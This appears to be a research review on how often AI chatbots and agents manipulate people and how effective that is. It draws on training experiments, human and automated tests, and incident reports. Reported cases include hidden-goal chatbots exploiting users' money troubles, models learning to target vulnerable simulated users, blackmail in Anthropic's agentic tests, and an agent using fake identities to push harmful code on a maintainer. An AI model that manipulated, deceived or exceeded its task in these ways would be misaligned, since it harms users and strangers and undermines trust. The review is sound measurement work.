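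The second part of the objection is that commercial training doesn't reward manipulation so directly. Companies usually combine several rewards, some of which penalise harmful answers. At Meta, the main reward came from trained annotators who ranked answers by how engaging they were. The company also built models to predict users' reactions, but used only two of them, for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation, to select training examples. Nie and colleagues say it is still an open question how to use such reactions effectively in reinforcement learning. A model also has less opportunity to target annotators, since it usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

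Still, this training increased engagement among real users. In week-long tests, seven of eight new models did better than the version they were tested against, and the best increased the depth of engagement by 19.4%. These figures don't show whether the chatbots became more manipulative or just more enjoyable to talk to. The GPT-4o update suggests that a modest change in the mixture of rewards can produce flattery, but it doesn't show that commercial training would produce the targeted encouragement seen in the simulations. OpenAI caught the problem within days because the flattery was obvious to so many users. It might have taken much longer to notice a change that affected only 2% of them.

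### How often training finds manipulation that pays

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot learned a harmful strategy in all four settings, even though it could discover the strategy only by chance and its earlier safety training worked against it. The researchers chose settings where they expected this to happen, so the result can't be used to estimate how often it happens in training generally. But it is good evidence that a small model will probably learn to give harmful answers if they reliably earn higher ratings and nothing else in the training penalises them.

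El and Zou's results are less consistent, perhaps because misleading the audience helped less. For each audience, there are 20 comparisons between a trained and an untrained model (two models, two training methods and five kinds of harmful content). Harmful content increased in 18 of them with the first audience and 13 with the second. Many of the changes are small, and the comparisons aren't independent because they share models and texts, so the counts can't be read as probabilities of 90% and 65%. The counts still suggest that competition for approval tends to make models less truthful.

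Training can cause problems even when the feedback doesn't reward harmful answers. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that repeatedly training a model on its own outputs can make it misaligned, even if the training looks benign. One of its experiments keeps updating a model on praise from simulated users who accept refusals without complaint. Such experiments could show how much of the harm comes from the updating itself and how much from users who reward bad answers.

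There is much less evidence about slow manipulation. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and the chatbots were not significantly more harmful than those trained on one or two steps. The researchers attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but their experiments don't test this.

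For a commercial chatbot, the largest uncertainty is how often manipulation increases the total reward the model receives in training. A company could investigate part of this without training a new model. It could take real conversations with users who seem to depend heavily on the chatbot, have independent experts judge the advice, and check whether harmful answers received more thumbs-up than good ones. If they did, training on those ratings would push the model towards harmful advice for these users. The company would then have to find out whether its other rewards were strong enough to prevent this.

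## In experiments with people, how often does an AI with a hidden goal manipulate, and does it work?

Simulated users can show whether a system learns to manipulate, but testing whether the manipulation works on people requires experiments with real people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) recorded people playing simple games and trained a neural network to predict each player's next choice. Using this network as a simulated player, they trained a second program, the adversary, through reinforcement learning to steer the player's choices. They then tested the adversary on new human players.

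In one of the games, players repeatedly chose between two options, either of which might give a reward. The adversary assigned the rewards in each round, and its objective was to get the player to choose one option, the target, as often as possible. It had to give both options the same number of rewards, but it could place the other option's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that option. Players picked the target about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an even split.

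Training on a narrow objective taught the adversary to influence people, so this can happen at least in a game. But the players had no information except rewards that the adversary controlled, whereas a person talking to a chatbot can question its claims or ignore it. In more recent experiments with chatbots, researchers have usually written the goal into the chatbot's instructions instead of training it to pursue one. These experiments show how a system behaves once it has a reason to influence people, and how people respond, but they can't show how often training leads a system to do so.

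### The same goal, with and without instructions to manipulate

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by their own company, with 10,101 participants. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, they rated a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and in the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements.

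The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of three conditions:

- A chatbot with a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- A chatbot with the same kind of hidden goal but no instructions to use those tactics. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- No chatbot. The participant read information cards that also favoured one side.

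Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their view again and made two decisions. The first was a commitment in principle only, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. The second involved a small bonus, which they could donate, invest or spend on a trial of the supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

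The second condition is the closest of the three to an AI agent with a narrow objective, because the chatbot had a result to achieve and nobody told it to manipulate. But it differs from the feed in section 1 in two ways. The ban on deception may have made manipulation rarer than it would be in a system whose owner cared only about results. On the other hand, the chatbot had to change the participant's mind to succeed, while a system rewarded for clicks may be able to do well without changing anyone.

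### How often the chatbot used manipulative tactics

The researchers looked for eight "manipulative cues": appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant, casting doubt on the participant's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. A language model checked every chatbot reply in the policy studies for these cues. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The most common were appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, and appeals to guilt.

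If cues occurred independently, about 84% of five-reply conversations with the first chatbot would contain at least one, compared with about 37% of those with the second. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower both figures. Longer conversations would raise them.

The human studies don't show how much of the 8.8% is due to the hidden goal, because they had no chatbot without one. Akbulut and colleagues tested one separately, with a language model playing the participant. When the chatbot's only task was to help the simulated participant decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. The rate was 22.3% when the chatbot had a hidden goal, about twelve times as high, and 64.5% when it was instructed to manipulate.

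The last two rates are more than double those from conversations with people. The researchers attribute the difference to how real and simulated participants behave. The researchers could also push the model harder when no real person was reading its replies.

The reliability of the 8.8% figure also depends on the judge's accuracy. The judge was right on 95% of clear examples labelled by outside experts. On difficult replies, most of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched human labels only 57% of the time, and the labellers confirmed 70% of the cues it reported. If 70% of its reports were also correct in the main studies, the hidden-goal chatbot's rate would fall from 8.8% to about 6%, before adding any cues the judge missed.

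People also disagree about what counts as a cue. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement, experts scored 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with laypeople. An appeal to fear, for example, counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger. One of the cards against facial recognition warned that the technology had led to the jailing of innocent people. Careful readers may disagree about whether a chatbot exaggerates when it repeats this, because the answer depends on details such as how often it happens.

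### Did people change their minds?

Akbulut and colleagues grouped participants by their first answer. Those who were neutral or already leaned towards the goal counted as *strengthened* if they moved at least halfway from that answer to the end of the scale. Those who leaned the other way counted as *reversed* if they crossed the midpoint. The table gives the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. Brackets show the odds ratio relative to the cards and its 95% confidence interval.

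| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39; 1.12–1.73) | 56% (1.46; 1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: view reversed | 31% | 46% (1.83; 1.43–2.35) | 49% (2.10; 1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25; 1.06–1.48) | 40% (1.34; 1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25; 0.98–1.58) | 15% (1.25; 0.99–1.58) |
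| Finance: preference strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53; 2.71–4.61) | 49% (4.76; 3.65–6.21) |
| Finance: preference reversed | 35% | 62% (3.05; 2.33–3.98) | 65% (3.44; 2.63–4.51) |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16; 0.93–1.45) | 20% (1.20; 0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38; 1.16–1.63) | 62% (1.52; 1.28–1.81) |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73; 0.58–0.93) | 59% (1.04; 0.82–1.32) |
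| Health: preference reversed | 46% | 41% (0.79; 0.62–1.02) | 55% (1.42; 1.11–1.82) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05; 0.85–1.29) | 21% (1.07; 0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% (1.02; 0.77–1.36) | 11% (1.16; 0.87–1.53) |

The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. Among participants who disagreed with the hidden-goal chatbot about a policy, 232 changed sides and 276 didn't, which gives odds of 0.84. With the cards, 174 changed sides and 379 didn't, which gives 0.46. The odds ratio is 0.84 divided by 0.46, or 1.83. Of every 100 people who initially disagreed, the chatbot changed the minds of about 14 more than the cards did, so the ratio doesn't mean that 83% more people changed their minds.

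The hidden-goal chatbot had its largest effects in finance, where it raised the share of reversals by 27 percentage points. In health it did no better than the cards on any outcome, and it strengthened fewer people's preferences. The health cards took the form of user reviews and were unusually persuasive. Participants also rated the chatbot's knowledge of health at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for finance and 4.3 for policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training on health topics made it follow its instructions rigidly and repeat itself.

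Decisions changed less than opinions. In finance, many more people preferred the fund the chatbot recommended, but hardly any more asked to see an adviser. The investment decision is also an indirect measure, because participants were investing in a strategy they had already chosen. Their decision may reflect their confidence in that strategy more than the chatbot's influence.

Few participants seem to have noticed that the chatbot was taking sides. Those who discussed policy with the hidden-goal chatbot rated it 3.7 out of 5 on average for providing a balanced and objective perspective, and the average was 3.5 when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate. The influence was therefore somewhat covert, even when the chatbot used no recognisable manipulative tactic.

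### Does more manipulation have more effect?

In the policy studies, the chatbot told to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the one with only a hidden goal, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between them. This is the main evidence for the finding in section 1 that the frequency of manipulative cues doesn't consistently predict success.

The evidence that the extra cues changed minds is weak. Reversals were about 3 percentage points more common with them, and a rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval from −3 to +9. The extra cues could therefore have had no effect, or they could have changed the minds of one more opponent in every eleven.

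Elsewhere, instructions to manipulate made a significant difference to three outcomes: strengthened preferences in finance, and both kinds of preference change in health. But the researchers didn't count cues in those studies, so it isn't clear that manipulation was the reason. In health, participants also found the chatbot with those instructions more knowledgeable (3.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8) and more enjoyable to talk to, and it may have been more persuasive because they enjoyed it more.

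Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues appeared in conversations where people changed. Participants tended to change less in the chatbot's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. The researchers revised these correlations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data, and they did not correct for testing many of them at once. The cues may also not have caused the differences, since a chatbot might resort to guilt when a participant is already resisting.

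Training a model to stop making guilt-inducing remarks could therefore improve its score on a manipulation test without reducing its influence on users.

### Differences between countries

Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. In the policy and health studies, for example, Indian participants were more likely to sign up for something or spend money, but less likely to move further in the direction they already leaned.

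These comparisons combine all three conditions, including the cards, so they show that people in some countries more often changed their answers or agreed to requests, but not that the chatbot had more influence there. Showing that would require comparing the gap between chatbot and cards across countries. The topics also varied by country, with Indian participants discussing farm subsidies and the minimum wage and British participants discussing high-speed rail and private school fees, so the differences between countries may come from the topics. Even so, an efficacy rate from one country is a poor guide to the rate in another.

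### A hidden goal compared with a neutral chatbot

The comparison with cards can't separate the effect of a hidden goal from the effect of a conversation, because the participants who met a chatbot had both. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separated them by giving all 233 participants a chatbot. Each participant worked through three imaginary situations, either financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful financial options were a suspiciously cheap product that turned out not to exist, a product over the buyer's budget, and one with a subscription that cost more in the long run.

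All the chatbots ran on GPT-4o. One had instructions to give unbiased help. Another had a hidden goal, set as a score: 100 points if the participant ended up favouring a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones, and 0 for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, urgency and guilt. Participants rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The table shows how often their favourite changed.

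| Change in favourite option | Neutral chatbot | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The hidden goal increased harmful changes by 33 percentage points in the financial situations and by 30 in the emotional ones. Each person made three choices, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of choices. If we cautiously assume that each person's three choices always went the same way, the interval for the financial situations is about 12 to 54 points. The effect is therefore very likely real, but its size is uncertain.

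The harmful changes also include switches from one harmful option to another, such as from favouring the overpriced tracker to favouring the non-existent one. The 61.4% is therefore not the share of people the chatbot led away from a good decision.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, because adding a list of tactics did not increase the harm. That fits the policy results from Akbulut and colleagues. But the hidden-goal chatbot in Sabour and colleagues' study was also given the participant's scores on a personality test, and it was instructed to reason about the participant's emotions and the weaknesses that go with their personality before choosing a strategy. That puts it somewhere between the two chatbots that Akbulut and colleagues tested.

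The points were part of a text describing what GPT-4o should aim for, and nobody used them as a reward to train it. The outcome that was best for the user got the lowest score, so the whole purpose was to harm her. A seller who rewards a chatbot for sales creates a weaker conflict, since some customers benefit from buying the product.

When participants in the financial situations were asked for their general impressions, 13% of those with the hidden-goal chatbot mentioned that it might have an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those with the chatbot that had the list of tactics. In the emotional situations, both figures were 10% or lower. More participants may have been suspicious, since the researchers didn't ask about motives directly. The difference in the financial situations is not statistically significant, but if it is real, explicit tactics made participants more suspicious of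 the chatbot without making it more effective.

### How far conversation can move people

Most experiments on AI influence measure persuasion of any kind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked about a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points on average, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3.

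Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. This suggests that at least part of the gap between the chatbot and the cards in the studies by Akbulut and colleagues came from the conversational format, and would have appeared with an honest chatbot too.

The experiments also tested what makes a model more persuasive:

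- An instruction to provide facts and evidence raised the effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Instructions to use psychological approaches, such as recasting the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive.
- A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model went with a gain of about 1.6 points.
- Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points.
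- Selecting replies for their predicted effect on beliefs added 2.3 points for open models, but less than one point for the most advanced commercial ones.

The last of these comes closest to optimising a chatbot for a narrow objective with real people. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model that predicted how much each reply would change the participant's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, similar to that of a much larger commercial model.

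Where these methods of prompting and selection made models more persuasive, they also made their claims less accurate, even though nobody told the small model to be less truthful. Selection for persuasiveness also increased the number of factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A system rewarded for changing minds may therefore learn to produce many claims with little regard for whether they are true. El and Zou's results in section 4 are consistent with this, but they came mostly from simulated audiences.

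Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary paid volunteers did and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had picked the issues and spent about eight hours on paid research, and they could earn up to £1,000 for doing well. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking with humans, depending on the group.

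The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and message length. Its usual replies were 294 words long and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Its advantage seems to come from supplying more information in the same time rather than from special insight into people's weaknesses.

### Why persuasion is only a loose bound on manipulation

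These figures are at best a rough upper limit on what manipulation could achieve in a conversation of the same length. If an AI moves people by 12 points in total, zero and 12 are only rough bounds on the part due to manipulation.

The AI in these experiments was told to persuade people, and telling it to offer evidence worked best. A system that was free to invent evidence, threaten people or play on their loneliness might do better, particularly if it had already learned which tactics worked on each person. But manipulation can also backfire. If appeals to guilt put people off, as the correlations in the policy studies suggest, honest arguments may have been more persuasive without the manipulation.

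How much of the effect is manipulation also depends on the definition. Nearly all of it may be manipulation by Klenk's criterion, because the models chose facts for their effect on the listener and not to help her see the reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues count a true and relevant fact as rational persuasion, whatever the speaker's goal. Under their definition, inaccurate claims would be manipulation if they were likely to damage the person's decision, but nobody has measured how much of the change in opinion those claims caused.

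Researchers could measure what each tactic contributes by randomising the tactics. They could give several chatbots the same goal and let them talk for the same length of time, while a filter removed false claims from one, emotional pressure from another and neither from a third. The two chatbots in the policy studies are a rough version of this comparison, but they differed in their whole set of instructions, and the uncertainty of six points either way is too large to rule out a meaningful effect.

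### From paid volunteers to ordinary users

Participants in all these experiments were mostly paid volunteers, and most had to stay for a minimum number of turns, whereas someone using a chatbot at home can leave at any time. This may make less difference than it seems to, because participants in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could stop after two turns without losing any pay and stayed for seven on average. Ordinary users may also trust a chatbot more if they have relied on it for months.

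Low stakes probably exaggerate the effects on opinions. Changing a rating has no consequences for participants, and careless ones may cross the midpoint by accident. Even among people who only read cards, 31 to 46% of those who started on the other side reversed their view. In Sabour and colleagues' scenarios, participants chose on behalf of an imaginary user with a prescribed budget, and some may have treated the chatbot's advice as part of the task.

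AI can influence people's actions as well as their survey answers. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report that AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real-money donations to Save the Children. This is evidence that AI can persuade people when something is at stake, but it is weak evidence about manipulation, since an honest case for the charity is easy to make.

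Almost all of the experiments ended after a single session. The 2025 experiments followed up some participants a month later, and 36 to 42% of the original effect remained. An immediate shift of 10 points would therefore shrink to about 4 after a month. But a user who talks to the same chatbot regularly might not return to her old view. If each monthly conversation moved her by 10 points and 40% of any accumulated shift survived each month, she would eventually be about 17 points from her original view after each conversation and about 7 points just before the next. No experiment has tested whether repeated effects add up in this way, and people may grow tired of an argument they have already heard.

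Average effects also don't show how influence is distributed. A mean shift of 4 points could come from everyone moving by 4, or from one person in ten moving by 40 while the others don't move. The second case is more worrying because chatbots in the section 4 experiments learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice.

These experiments are too small to detect such a minority. Suppose a hidden goal reversed the views of 2% of people and had no effect on the rest, raising the share of reversals from 46% to 48%. Researchers would need nearly 10,000 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Akbulut and colleagues had about 500 per condition for this outcome in each topic.

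Studies have also found little evidence that particular types of people are more vulnerable. Sabour and colleagues report that participants with lower self-esteem made worse financial choices after talking to the chatbots, but they examined 27 personal characteristics and circumstances in each of two domains and found two significant results, about as many as chance would produce. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 for the better informed), but otherwise fairly similar across ages, political views and personalities. These are broad groups, however, and a person in a mental health crisis may respond very differently from the average member of any of them.

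Researchers can't easily fill this gap by recruiting such people. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical illness, to protect them, and Akbulut and colleagues leave vulnerable groups to future work. Experiments that deliberately expose people to manipulation will probably keep excluding those it is most likely to harm, so evidence about them has to come from records of how they already use chatbots.

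## How often do language models manipulate in automated tests and in real use?

Researchers can measure how often a model tries to manipulate without using human participants. They can send it prepared messages or have another model play the user, then use a separate model to judge the replies. These tests measure propensity but not efficacy, because there is no real person to influence. They are cheap enough to cover thousands of conversations, including some with simulated users who claim to be desperate or alone. Records of real use include people who are actually in those situations, but outside researchers can seldom see the records.

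### Prompts designed to bring out bad behaviour

A *dark pattern* is a design that steers users against their own intentions, such as a cancel button that is hard to find. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models for six dark patterns. They wrote example prompts for each pattern and had language models generate more, for a total of 660. Each model answered each prompt once. Three of the 14 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, then judged all 9,240 replies.

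| Pattern | What the judges looked for | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to build a friendship with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous or misleading content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Posing as a person, or as something other than a chatbot | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
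| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to agree with the user | 13% |

The average was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to 61% (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B). But the researchers wrote the prompts to draw out these patterns. In the prompts for user retention, for example, people ask the chatbot for friendship and emotional support, so a warm reply may be enough to count. Harmful generation often isn't manipulation of the user, because the user has asked for the harmful content, as in one prompt that requests an essay in praise of starvation diets.

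The 48% is therefore a failure rate on prompts meant to provoke these patterns, and ordinary users may encounter them much less often. The differences between models are more informative, because every model answered the same prompts. But the models were tested without the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, and newer models have since replaced all 14.

### Longer conversations and hidden goals

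Tests of single replies miss manipulation that takes several messages to develop. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on 1,000 scenarios of four turns each, on subjects such as shopping, politics and emotional support. In each scenario, the tested model has a main objective that the user can't see. GPT-4o plays the user and also rates the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 strategies, such as false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence. When rating, it also reads the reasoning that the tested model wrote before each reply.

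Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 each averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150. These scores measure intensity, and we can't convert them into a rate. A total of 30 could come from three strategies used at full strength or from all 15 used slightly.

Yue and colleagues also changed the instructions for two of the models. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 points when they told it to pursue a particular result, such as keeping the user talking, and fell by 1.41 points when they told it to respect the user's autonomy. With GPT-5.4, neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted.

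*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) also finds that manipulation rates vary widely with the prompt and the scenario. The most extreme rates occurred only when instructions explicitly permitted the behaviour, and models that ranked badly on one task did not necessarily rank badly on another. A model may therefore have a different manipulation rate for each kind of task and instruction, rather than a single overall rate.

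Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*) come closest to measuring how often an assistant with a narrow objective manipulates people. They collected 619,600 single replies from 15 models playing customer assistants. For each of 540 decisions between two options, they first asked each model 20 times which option it would recommend. They then gave it the goal of getting the customer to choose the other one.

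In one case, an airline customer asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and said money was extremely tight. When the assistant had no goal, it recommended the refund all 20 times. When its goal was to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

The table shows how often the nine open models in the test steered customers towards the option they would not normally recommend.

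| Instructions to the assistant | Replies that steered the customer |
|---|---|
| No goal | 13.9% |
| Goal stated plainly | 54.1% |
| Goal stated, with an order to hide it and sound neutral | 26.2% |
| Goal stated as approved company policy | 62.5% |
| Goal stated, with 100 points for success | 69.3% |

Much of this steering was ordinary sales talk. To test whether the models also exploited people's difficulties, Jiang and colleagues compared customers who mentioned a difficulty with otherwise identical customers who said the opposite. When the instructions stated the goal plainly, exploitation rose by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who were short of money than for those who said money was no issue, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones. Nobody had told the models to use these difficulties. Similarly, in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues in the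 previous section, a hidden goal was enough to make manipulative cues more common.

Google's Gemini models steered the customer in 86.5 to 91.4% of replies when they had a plainly stated goal, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol did so in at most 2.1% under any instructions. The goal always contradicted the model's own advice. The conflict would be weaker for a company whose product suits many of its customers, and the model would probably manipulate less.

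### What an automated judge gets wrong

All these rates depend on a judge that makes mistakes. Kran and colleagues compared their judges with three people who labelled 1,680 replies. The judges agreed with the people 86 to 89% of the time. For sycophancy, the Gemini judge agreed with people on 89% of replies but scored only 0.27 on the scale from section 5, which corrects for chance agreement. Sycophancy was rare, so a judge that never reported any would also have agreed with people most of the time. For sneaking, the most common pattern in the test, the judges scored between 0.42 and 0.56.

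Judges can also be biased. The Gemini judge detected less brand bias in its own family's replies than the other two judges did. In the tests by Yue and colleagues, instructions to be objective and complete raised DeepSeek-V3.2's scores for obfuscation and tactical deception. The researchers suspect that the model was only wording its replies more cautiously, in which case the judge scored caution as manipulation.

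Exploitation is particularly hard to tell from sympathy, because a kind reply and a manipulative one may both mention that the customer is short of money. When Jiang and colleagues asked ordinary language models to separate exploitative replies from other sales talk, even the best were right only about 62% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Models they trained for the task reached 83%. Two human annotators also had difficulty, scoring 0.69 on whether a reply exploited the customer, compared with 0.90 on whether it steered her.

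The damage that such errors do depends on how common manipulation is. Let *p* be the true share of manipulative conversations, *s* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of innocent conversations that it wrongly flags. The judge then reports a rate of

$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose that a judge flags 90% of manipulative conversations (*s*) and 1% of the others (*f*). If half of all conversations are manipulative, it flags 45.5%, which is close to the true rate. If one in 1,000 is manipulative, it flags about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged conversations are manipulative. Analysts who know *s* and *f* can calculate the true rate *p* from the flagged rate *r* using *p* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*), but when manipulation is rare, they need to know *f* very precisely.

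Simulated users add another source of error because the tested model may behave differently with a real person, as it did in the tests by Akbulut and colleagues. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) urges caution in using simulated users to evaluate chatbots, because earlier work found flaws in simulated participants in social science.

### Agents that threaten or deceive to finish a task

Language models increasingly work as agents that can send emails, run programs and use websites, so they can manipulate people other than their users. In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran experiments on what it calls *agentic misalignment*. It gave models a goal and considerable autonomy, then put an obstacle in their way. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic reports that models from every major developer it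 tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, such as blackmail or corporate espionage.

The main objection to these experiments is that the scenarios left the models few other ways to reach their goals. To estimate how often models blackmail people in real use, we would have to multiply the blackmail rate in such situations by how often they occur. If a model resorted to blackmail in half of them, but only one task in a million led to one, it would blackmail someone in one task out of two million. Nobody has measured how often these situations occur. Anthropic wrote that it knew of no such blackmail in real deployments, by its own models or other companies'.

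Blackmail is also closer to coercion than to manipulation under section 1's definitions, because the victim knows about the threat. A more relevant case occurred in July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models in 122 runs of cybersecurity exercises. In ten of those runs, an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond its task.

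In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The agent's objective was to solve the exercise. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing that objective.

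Ten of 122 runs (8.2%) contained unsanctioned actions, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 14.4%. AISI lists 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
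| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

These rates count every kind of unsanctioned action, including some that were not attempts to influence people. If only one run had involved deceiving anyone, the rate of manipulation would be 0.8%, with an interval of 0.1 to 4.5%. The intervals are also too narrow, because they assume that the runs were independent, but one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

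The conditions were also unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters and allowed open internet access. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended scope. The error doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents believed that the situation was fictional, and says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

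The incident shows that an agent with a narrow objective can start deceiving strangers without anyone asking it to. Agents also exceeded their limits in other incidents reported that summer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, on the same day as AISI, a second testing organisation disclosed incidents in which models tried to compromise other people's systems.

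### What people ask of Claude

Companies that run chatbots can look for manipulation in real conversations. Anthropic employees and outside researchers did something close to this with 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for *disempowerment potential*, which they divide into three types:

- **Reality distortion:** The chatbot might lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against her.
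- **Value judgment distortion:** The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** The user leaves important personal decisions or actions to the chatbot, such as what to write to someone she loves.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion potential was the most common severe type, at 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1,140 in the sample. The severe rate for each of the other two types was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

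Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and later regretting it. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never return to say so.

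The averages combine topics with very different rates. Moderate or severe potential occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. A chatbot used mainly for personal advice could therefore have a much higher overall rate than Claude, even if it answered every question as Claude would.

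The classifier is a weak point. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. But severe cases are rare in ordinary traffic, so a classifier that rated everything as mild would also be within one level almost every time. The accuracy of the 0.076% figure depends on how often the classifier rates an innocent conversation as severe. If it did so once in 1,300 conversations, false alarms alone would account for the whole figure. The initial screening probably reduces false alarms, but it also misses about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. The researchers warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

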